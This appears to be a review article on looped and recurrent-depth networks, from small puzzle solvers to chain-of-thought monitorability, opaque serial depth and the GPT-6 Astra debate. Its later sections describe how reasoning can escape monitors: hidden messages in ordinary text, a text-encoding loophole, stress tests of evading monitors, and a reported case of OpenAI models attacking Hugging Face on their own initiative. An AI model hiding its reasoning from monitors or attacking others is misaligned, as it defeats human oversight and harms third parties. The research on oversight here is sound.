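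Bansal and colleagues made two changes. The first, which they call recall, feeds the input to the network again at every round, as Huginn later did. In the second, a change to training, they run the network for a random number of rounds, treat the result as a new starting point, and train the network to reach the answer in a further random number of rounds. Because the network can't rely on the round number, it has to learn a step that makes progress from any starting point.

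With both changes, networks trained on 32-bit strings solved 97% of 512-bit strings, and networks trained on 9×9 mazes solved 97% of 59×59 mazes. Networks with recall alone solved 83% of the 59×59 mazes, and those without recall solved essentially none. The networks with both changes also solved 74 of 100 201×201 mazes, using about 2,000 rounds, or 10,000 layers. Of the 26 failures, 20 had only one wrong pixel.

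These networks settle on a solution that depends on the problem, not the starting state. When Bansal and colleagues erased the state after 50 rounds, the network solved the maze again. When they swapped in the state from a different maze, it went back to solving the maze in its input. Such a network doesn't need a halting rule to keep extra rounds from spoiling its answers, but without one it still wastes thousands of rounds on a small maze. Penalizing running time may be risky, though. In a preliminary experiment, networks with this penalty solved 72% of the 512-bit strings and none of the 59×59 mazes.

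This is strong evidence that a network can learn a method and extend it, but the tasks suit the network's design. Each layer combines only neighbouring cells, so information needs more layers to cross a larger maze. Prefix sums don't require a long chain of sequential steps, since constant-depth circuits with majority gates can count 1s. On chess puzzles, where harder problems use a board of the same size, the two changes raised accuracy by only about four points. *DART* (2026), a newer training method, addresses the separate problem that invalid solutions vastly outnumber valid ones.

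Looping also seems to help a network learn a step-by-step method. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, trained transformers to follow up to 15 arrows around a ring of 16 points. A four-layer block applied eight times learned the task in all five training runs, while 32 separate layers never did at the same learning rate. At a lower rate, the separate layers succeeded in four of five runs. The looped network moved gradually along the chain of points over successive rounds, but in the network with separate layers, all the intermediate points appeared in the last few layers. The test used the same numbers of arrows as the training, so it doesn't measure extrapolation to longer chains.

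### Two small puzzle solvers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, applied repeated computation to harder puzzles. Their model, HRM, has 27 million weights in two modules of four layers each. A fast module works on details while a slow one holds the overall plan:

fast state = F(fast state + slow state + x), twice

slow state = S(fast state + slow state), once

Here x is the puzzle. The model runs this cycle twice per pass and makes up to 16 passes, each starting from the states the previous one left. That gives up to 384 layers in sequence. Training corrects the answer after every pass but doesn't trace errors back into earlier passes, which saves memory.

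Sudoku-Extreme provides 1,000 training puzzles, and HRM trained on about 1,000 shuffled versions of each. An ordinary solving program guesses and backtracks an average of 22 times per puzzle. Maze-Hard has 1,000 training mazes, each 30×30 with a shortest route of more than 110 steps. ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2 allow two attempts per puzzle. The Sudoku and maze test puzzles are about as hard as the training puzzles, so these benchmarks test whether a small network can use a long computation, not whether it can solve harder puzzles than those it trained on, as the maze networks did.

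The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) introduced in *Less is More*, replaces both modules with one two-layer network. It keeps a current answer y and a set of working notes z:

z = f(x, y, z), six times

y = f(y, z), once

TRM runs this cycle three times per pass, which makes 42 layers, or 672 over 16 passes. The table compares the models with an ordinary transformer that answers in one pass after the same kind of training:

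| Model | Weights | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass transformer | 27 million | 0% | 0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| TRM without attention | 5 million (Sudoku), 19 million (others) | 87.4% | 0% | 29.6% | 2.4% |

The version without attention combines cells by their fixed positions, which works for 81-cell Sudokus but fails on 900-cell mazes.

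The largest improvement came from changing how errors are traced back during training. HRM traces them through only the last step of each module, on the assumption that the states have already settled. Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out that HRM's own measurements show they haven't. Tracing errors through a full cycle raised TRM's Sudoku score from 56.5% to 87.4%. Using four layers with fewer repetitions lowered it to 79.5%, probably because a larger network overfits so few puzzles. More repetition didn't always help, since four cycles of eight updates scored 84.2%. Removing the separate answer y lowered the score to 71.9%. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes this drop to z having to store the answer as well as the reasoning, but *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites a rival conjecture that y helps by keeping earlier steps available.

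### What mattered on ARC-AGI

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI competitions, tested HRM on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes how ARC Prize then changed one part of the system at a time. An ordinary transformer of the same size, trained with the same procedure, came within about five points of HRM, so the two-speed design contributed little.

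The outer loop, which feeds each pass's result into the next, mattered much more. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from training with the loop. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher on its first pass than a model trained with only one pass, and further passes at test time added relatively little.

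*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a published copy of TRM, which scored 38.25% after the first recursion step and 40.5% after the fourth. Running it past its training depth did not change the score. Wang and colleagues had also found that extra computation at test time helped HRM on Sudoku but hardly at all on ARC-AGI. They say most ARC-AGI solutions need only a few transformations. ARC-AGI scores are therefore poor evidence that running longer solves harder problems.

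Both models also learn ARC-AGI tasks in an unusual way, by associating each puzzle's rule with an identification code. HRM's input contains only the new grid and this code, not the example pairs, so the model has to learn the rule during training. A new task therefore needs a new code and more training. HRM's training data includes the example pairs from the test tasks, but not the test answers. When ARC Prize trained HRM on the test tasks alone, leaving out 560 others, it still scored 31%, compared with the 41% originally reported. Replacing the codes with wrong ones reduced TRM's score from 40% to zero.

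Altered copies of the puzzles, with rotated grids or swapped colours, also raised scores. HRM's designers made 1,000 copies of each puzzle, but ARC Prize found that 300 did nearly as well and that 30 came within four points. TRM also answers 1,000 altered copies of each test puzzle and takes the most common answer. Roye-Azar and colleagues measured a score of 29.25% with a single copy, compared with 40% with all 1,000.

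### Puzzle solvers and general reasoning

DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini all scored 0% on Maze-Hard, and R1 also scored 0% on Sudoku-Extreme. The comparison with the small networks is limited because those networks had trained on each type of puzzle, while the language models were general-purpose. The one-pass transformer in the table is a fairer comparison because it had the same training as the small networks. It also scored 0%, which is good evidence that repeated computation lets a small network learn a long procedure without worked solutions.

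A Sudoku solver has the rules in its weights and everything else it needs in the grid, whereas general reasoning also involves recalling facts and working out which rules apply. The looped language models gained much less on factual questions than on arithmetic. Hoover and colleagues' simple energy model also showed that Sudoku isn't a demanding test of learning.

ARC-AGI comes closer to testing general reasoning. The small networks do remarkably well on it for their size, but their lead over language models was brief and partial. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's own comparison, a system built on Grok 4 scored 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, while TRM scored 7.8%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2025) reports that by December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% and a system built on Gemini 3 Pro 54%.

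### The Continuous Thought Machine

Darlow, Regan and colleagues (2025) designed the Continuous Thought Machine, a network that takes a series of internal steps, or ticks, on each input, even a still image. Each neuron has its own small network that processes its recent inputs, and the model computes its answer from how the activity of pairs of neurons varies together over time.

The loss for each image averages the errors at two ticks, the one with the lowest error and the one where the model is most certain. Training therefore doesn't specify when the model should answer, and the model can reach its best answer early on an easy image without a penalty on time.

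On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs to classify, the model reached a certainty of 0.8 in fewer than 10 of the 50 ticks for most images, while a minority took far longer. At that threshold, it answered only about 80% of the images. This suggests that easy inputs need fewer ticks, but "easy" here is defined by the model's own certainty. A fixed network with 152 layers also processes each image before the first tick, so a large part of the computation is the same for every image.

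### InfiLoop and latent overthinking

In October 2026, Li, Muhtar and colleagues reported in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* that puzzle solvers can lose accuracy when they run for too long, as the early maze networks did. They ran a TRM on Sudoku-Extreme for longer than usual. Its accuracy peaked at 62.2% after 468 layers and fell to 58.1% after 1,872. In the second half of the run, it changed 21% of its correct cells to a wrong digit at least once. About a fifth of its solutions were no longer correct 36 updates after it first found them. Li and colleagues call this latent overthinking. TRM receives the puzzle again as it runs, so recall alone doesn't prevent overthinking.

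They blame the rule that each new state completely replaces the old one. Their own model, InfiLoop, has 7 million weights and moves only part of the way:

new state = old state + γ × (candidate − old state)

γ = e / (βD + e)

The candidate is the block's latest output, e is a weight the model computes from it, D is the total weight of earlier outputs, and β is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of older outputs. The state moves 80% of the way to the candidate if e is 4 and βD is 1, but only 20% if those values are swapped. TRM in effect always uses γ = 1.

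The weight e came to work as a check on the answer without separate training. On puzzles that InfiLoop solved, γ averaged about 0.40 during the search and jumped to 0.91 at the update that completed the board. InfiLoop kept all its solutions in the test where TRM lost a fifth of its own. A version trained without the learned score reached 84.1% instead of 90.9%, so smaller steps alone don't explain the gain.

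InfiLoop's best reported scores are 97.9% on Sudoku-Extreme, 87.4% on Maze-Hard, 49.1% on ARC-AGI-1 and 13.6% on ARC-AGI-2. The last is the highest among the 7-million-weight models in the comparison, but a model with 14 million weights scored at least 16%. The study of longer runs used a sample of Sudoku puzzles and a different setting, and its scores are lower:

| Layers run | InfiLoop's accuracy |
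|---|---|
| 936 | 86.5% |
| 1,872 | 90.9% |
| 3,744 | 92.4% |
| 24,960 | 92.74% |

Accuracy keeps rising beyond 20,000 layers, but the last row uses almost seven times as much computation as the row above it for a gain of about a third of a percentage point. Movahedi and colleagues' model, which stops when its state settles, reached 91.63% at the same depth.

The paper's evidence that overthinking is a general problem is also mixed. In the same study, a TRM that Li and colleagues had retrained with the published recipe scored 83.65% after 24,960 layers, above the 73.6% they measured for it in the main comparison. Replacing the whole state at each step evidently doesn't always make longer runs less accurate.

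InfiLoop also did not adjust its computation to the puzzle in these tests. At 1,872 layers, it solved every puzzle with 45 to 52 empty cells and 59.5% of those with 60, but it ran all 1,872 layers on each one. The weight e might make a good halting rule, since it is highest for correct boards, but only if it is clearly lower for boards with just one or two mistakes.

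## Internal reasoning that leaves no text

A standard transformer can carry out long reasoning only by writing some of it down, because nothing but the chosen token returns from the top layer to the bottom. This limits the model but helps people supervise it, because they can read what it wrote. The more steps a network can take between tokens, for example by looping its layers, the less of its reasoning has to appear as text.

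### Why long reasoning has to be written

In July 2025, around forty researchers, including Tomek Korbak and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a position paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring a fragile opportunity for AI safety. They came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several other organisations, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). They argue that a model that needs many serial steps to plan something harmful has to put some of the plan into words, where a monitor, often another language model, can catch it.

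Reading this text has already proved useful. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. According to Peter Wildeford, policy director at the AI Policy Network, reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*).

The argument doesn't cover harmful acts that take little planning. It also depends on the words meaning what they seem to mean, but a transformer can in principle hide a message in ordinary-looking text. Some evidence suggests this is hard in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite stress tests on tasks that models could do well only by writing out their reasoning. Researchers searched for prompts that would let the models evade a monitor and still succeed at the tasks, but the models struggled.

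The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026) recommends that, all else being equal, developers prefer designs that need written reasoning for serial work until other methods of inspecting a network give similar insight. The "all else being equal" condition leaves a company free to decide that a cheaper or stronger model is worth the loss of readable reasoning.

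### Counting the steps between readable points

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how much a network can compute without producing text by treating it as a circuit, as complexity theorists do. They don't count layers because it's unclear what counts as one. Normalisation might be a layer of its own, for instance, and attention takes more steps than a simple multiplication. Each gate in the circuit adds or multiplies two numbers, picks the larger or smaller of them, or applies a function to a single number. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n levels of gates, rounded up, because the circuit adds them in pairs.

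A network's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between points in the computation that a person can read, normally the tokens. The path is measured in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the network. Without the size limit, any network would count as shallow, because a huge table could list the answer to every possible input. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, so the published figures are upper bounds, each based on a known circuit.

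Their small example has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The hidden units apply ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero.

| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total is 9 levels. If a person could read the four numbers that leave the first hidden layer, the longest unreadable stretch would fall to 7 levels. Widening both hidden layers from four units to 4,000 would raise the total only to 29, because adding 4,000 numbers in pairs takes 12 levels.

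The bound for Google's Gemma 3 models, at the longest text they accept, is 4,490 steps for the version with 1 billion weights and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps to the smaller model's bound and 20 to the larger model's.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released an automatic calculator, which gives figures about 28% higher because it misses some shortcuts. They used it to argue that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than ordinary ones. But Engels and colleagues calculated a higher bound for a Gemma 4 mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion weights (21,235) than for an ordinary Gemma 4 model with 31 billion (13,750). A difference that large between similar models may partly reflect how tight each bound is.

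The table counts each layer, and each move from one token to the next, as one step. Each step contains a short chain of operations whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the network's width and, for attention, of the text's length. The differences between architectures are much larger than this added depth.

| Architecture | Longest unreadable path | With 40 layers and 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
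| Standard transformer | Layers | 40 |
| Looped transformer, four rounds | Layers × rounds | 160 |
| Recurrent network | Layers + tokens | 10,040 |
| Continuous thoughts | Layers × thoughts | 400,000 |
| Lasting memory of internal states | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

In a recurrent network, a path of computation can go up a layer or across to the next token, but never back down to a lower layer. Each continuous thought, as in Coconut, feeds the top layer's output back into the bottom layer, which adds a full pass through the layers to the path.

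Some recurrent designs are shallower than they appear in the table. Sheffield and colleagues point out that software can run Mamba, a well-known recurrent design, in a parallel form that adds only moderate depth. A looped transformer can be deeper than it looks if its rounds share one key-value cache. The first round on a new token can then use the last round's results for earlier tokens, so the unreadable path grows with the length of the text. Sharing the cache saves memory, so developers have a reason to do it.

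### What counts as readable

All these figures depend on which points in the computation a person can read. Engels and colleagues calculated a depth bound of 608,016 for Google's text diffusion model, DiffusionGemma, assuming nobody can read what passes between its denoising steps. That is 28.6 times the bound for the matching Gemma 4 model. If people can read what passes between steps, the bound falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 bound. The higher figure assumes the model runs all 48 steps, and the usual 12 to 16 would give about a third of it.

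Engels and colleagues tested whether the blends of likely tokens that pass between steps carried anything a person couldn't read. They cut each blend down to a few tokens, keeping either the eight most likely or every token with a probability of at least 3%. Either method was enough to match the full model on coding, maths and science benchmarks.

Most of the more probable tokens were just predictions of the final text. The lists of eight also contained many odd tokens, mainly because the model often gave nearly all the probability to its top token, which left the other seven fairly arbitrary.

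This is good evidence for the lower figure, at least in this model. But someone who can read every version of the canvas may still not see why one turned into the next, because all 256 tokens can change at each step. Engels and colleagues also warn that a different design, or a lot of reinforcement learning, could make the blends much harder to read.

### A definition that works before training

Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted a measure that a company could determine before training a model. In their November 2026 paper, a token counts as readable only if the model first learned it by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images. Designers may not let the model pass on invented tokens, blends of tokens or internal vectors, or retrain it to use tokens as a code for something else. They also may not trace errors back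 through a token during training, because the resulting small adjustments could give the token a meaning that no reader would recognise.

The rule about codes closes a loophole. An engineer could train one network to turn a model's internal vectors into fluent paragraphs and another to turn the paragraphs back into vectors. The model would then be using text that looks like reasoning to pass vectors to itself.

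These rules give DiffusionGemma a high depth, despite the evidence that people can read its intermediate states. The rules also count a chain of thought as readable even if reinforcement learning has turned it into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because nobody can tell before training how legible the text will stay. A company using their measure would therefore still have to check whether people can follow what its model writes.

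Their gates are also more powerful than those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, since each can apply any function to two 32-bit values. This lowers the bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model from 4,490 to 1,954, though the model is the same. To make figures comparable, they suggest that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a known model's. For a standard transformer, they give the approximation

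depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the width, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the logarithms are rounded up. A model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, reading 131,072 tokens, has a depth of 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Running all its layers four times would raise this to about 27,500, and 1,000 continuous thoughts would raise it to almost 7 million.

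No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and Sheffield and colleagues project that depth will double only every three to four years if companies keep scaling the standard design. They acknowledge that the measure also counts steps that can't do any significant hidden reasoning. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro adds 12,200 steps to one path through the network by repeatedly normalising tables of 16 numbers, an operation with no learned weights.

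### GPT-6 Astra

At the start of September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's exclusive *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that part of the model uses recurrent depth, another name for looping.

According to Tech Brew, Ryan Greenblatt warned that this could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the story was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts told Kahn that they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might copy the technique and take it further.

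Pachocki replied on 2 September that he wanted to "prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is right, Astra's hidden chains of reasoning are far shorter than those continuous thoughts would allow. A 60-layer network that runs twice is about as deep as a 120-layer network that runs once, so the loop matters mainly because it makes depth easier to add.

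OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth. Sheffield and colleagues think the company's best models just before Astra may have been slightly shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. At the growth rate the researchers project for standard models, that increase would take several years.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, answered that others might go further even if OpenAI did not. He asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications.

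How far others go will depend partly on how much they gain from loops. Kahn's article says loops reduce computing power by 50% to 90%, but comparisons that match computation show a much smaller benefit. In one that Raschka cites, which also matched the number of weights and the size of the cache, running the middle half of the layers twice reduced training computation by an estimated 7% to 18%. Raschka also describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs its 22 layers twice. Its developers decided that a third round wasn't worth the extra computation.

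These results suggest that companies will find a few rounds attractive but have little reason to use hundreds. The full-bandwidth transformer is probably a greater threat to readable reasoning, because it carries a hidden state from each token to the next, alongside the words.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI is confident that architectural changes did not cause this, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear but think greater depth may have contributed significantly.

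Astra also needs fewer tokens than Sol to reach the same accuracy. Raschka thinks Astra very likely uses some form of looping, but doesn't think looping is needed to explain the shorter reasoning. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, and he doubts that anyone seriously worries about Sol because of this. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and needs to backtrack less.

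Raschka's comparison shows that short reasoning isn't evidence of a loop, but it doesn't show that extra depth has no effect. He accepts that more repetition or a larger model could move some of the work from the tokens into the layers. In the experimental evidence he cites, a full-bandwidth transformer with a billion weights wrote shorter solutions to maths problems without losing accuracy, but the difference disappeared once the researchers trained the model to follow instructions.

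On 6 September, Pachocki offered other explanations in *An Alien Mind* (2026). OpenAI avoids supervising its models' reasoning in training, so that they have no incentive to hide anything in it. But models now mix reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and, because of better pretraining, at solving problems without writing anything. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reports that Greenblatt had remarked on this last ability in Astra, which seemed to him to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head".

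Trained networks leave much of their depth unused for long chains of reasoning, so better training can let a model do more reasoning without writing it out, even with no added layers. Opaque serial depth limits how long a hidden chain of reasoning can be, but a company also has to test how close its model comes to that limit.

### Proposals to report depth

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (10 September 2026) asks companies to publish the rough range of opaque serial depth across their most capable general-purpose models. The range would include internal prototypes at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, partly because a company can abandon a design more easily while it is still a prototype.

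Outside evaluators would verify the figures. They may not need to see the architecture, since interviews with employees might be enough if employees also had a way to report false statements to the evaluators.

Redwood Research suggests that companies could also measure what their models can do without written reasoning, which would reveal gains from better use of the same depth. It also wants to know whether AI agents exchange internal states with one another, because some methods add little depth but still let agents communicate unseen. Each company would publish a policy explaining which designs it considers risky and how it weighs performance against monitorability.

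Part of this could go through an existing channel. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, must send the EU's AI Office a report on each new model's evaluations and safeguards by the time the model reaches the market, according to The Next Web.

Pachocki promised to share more about Astra's architecture, but in November Sheffield and colleagues still did not know the depth of any closed model. They would be surprised if one exceeded 34,000, twice the highest figure for open models that reason in text.
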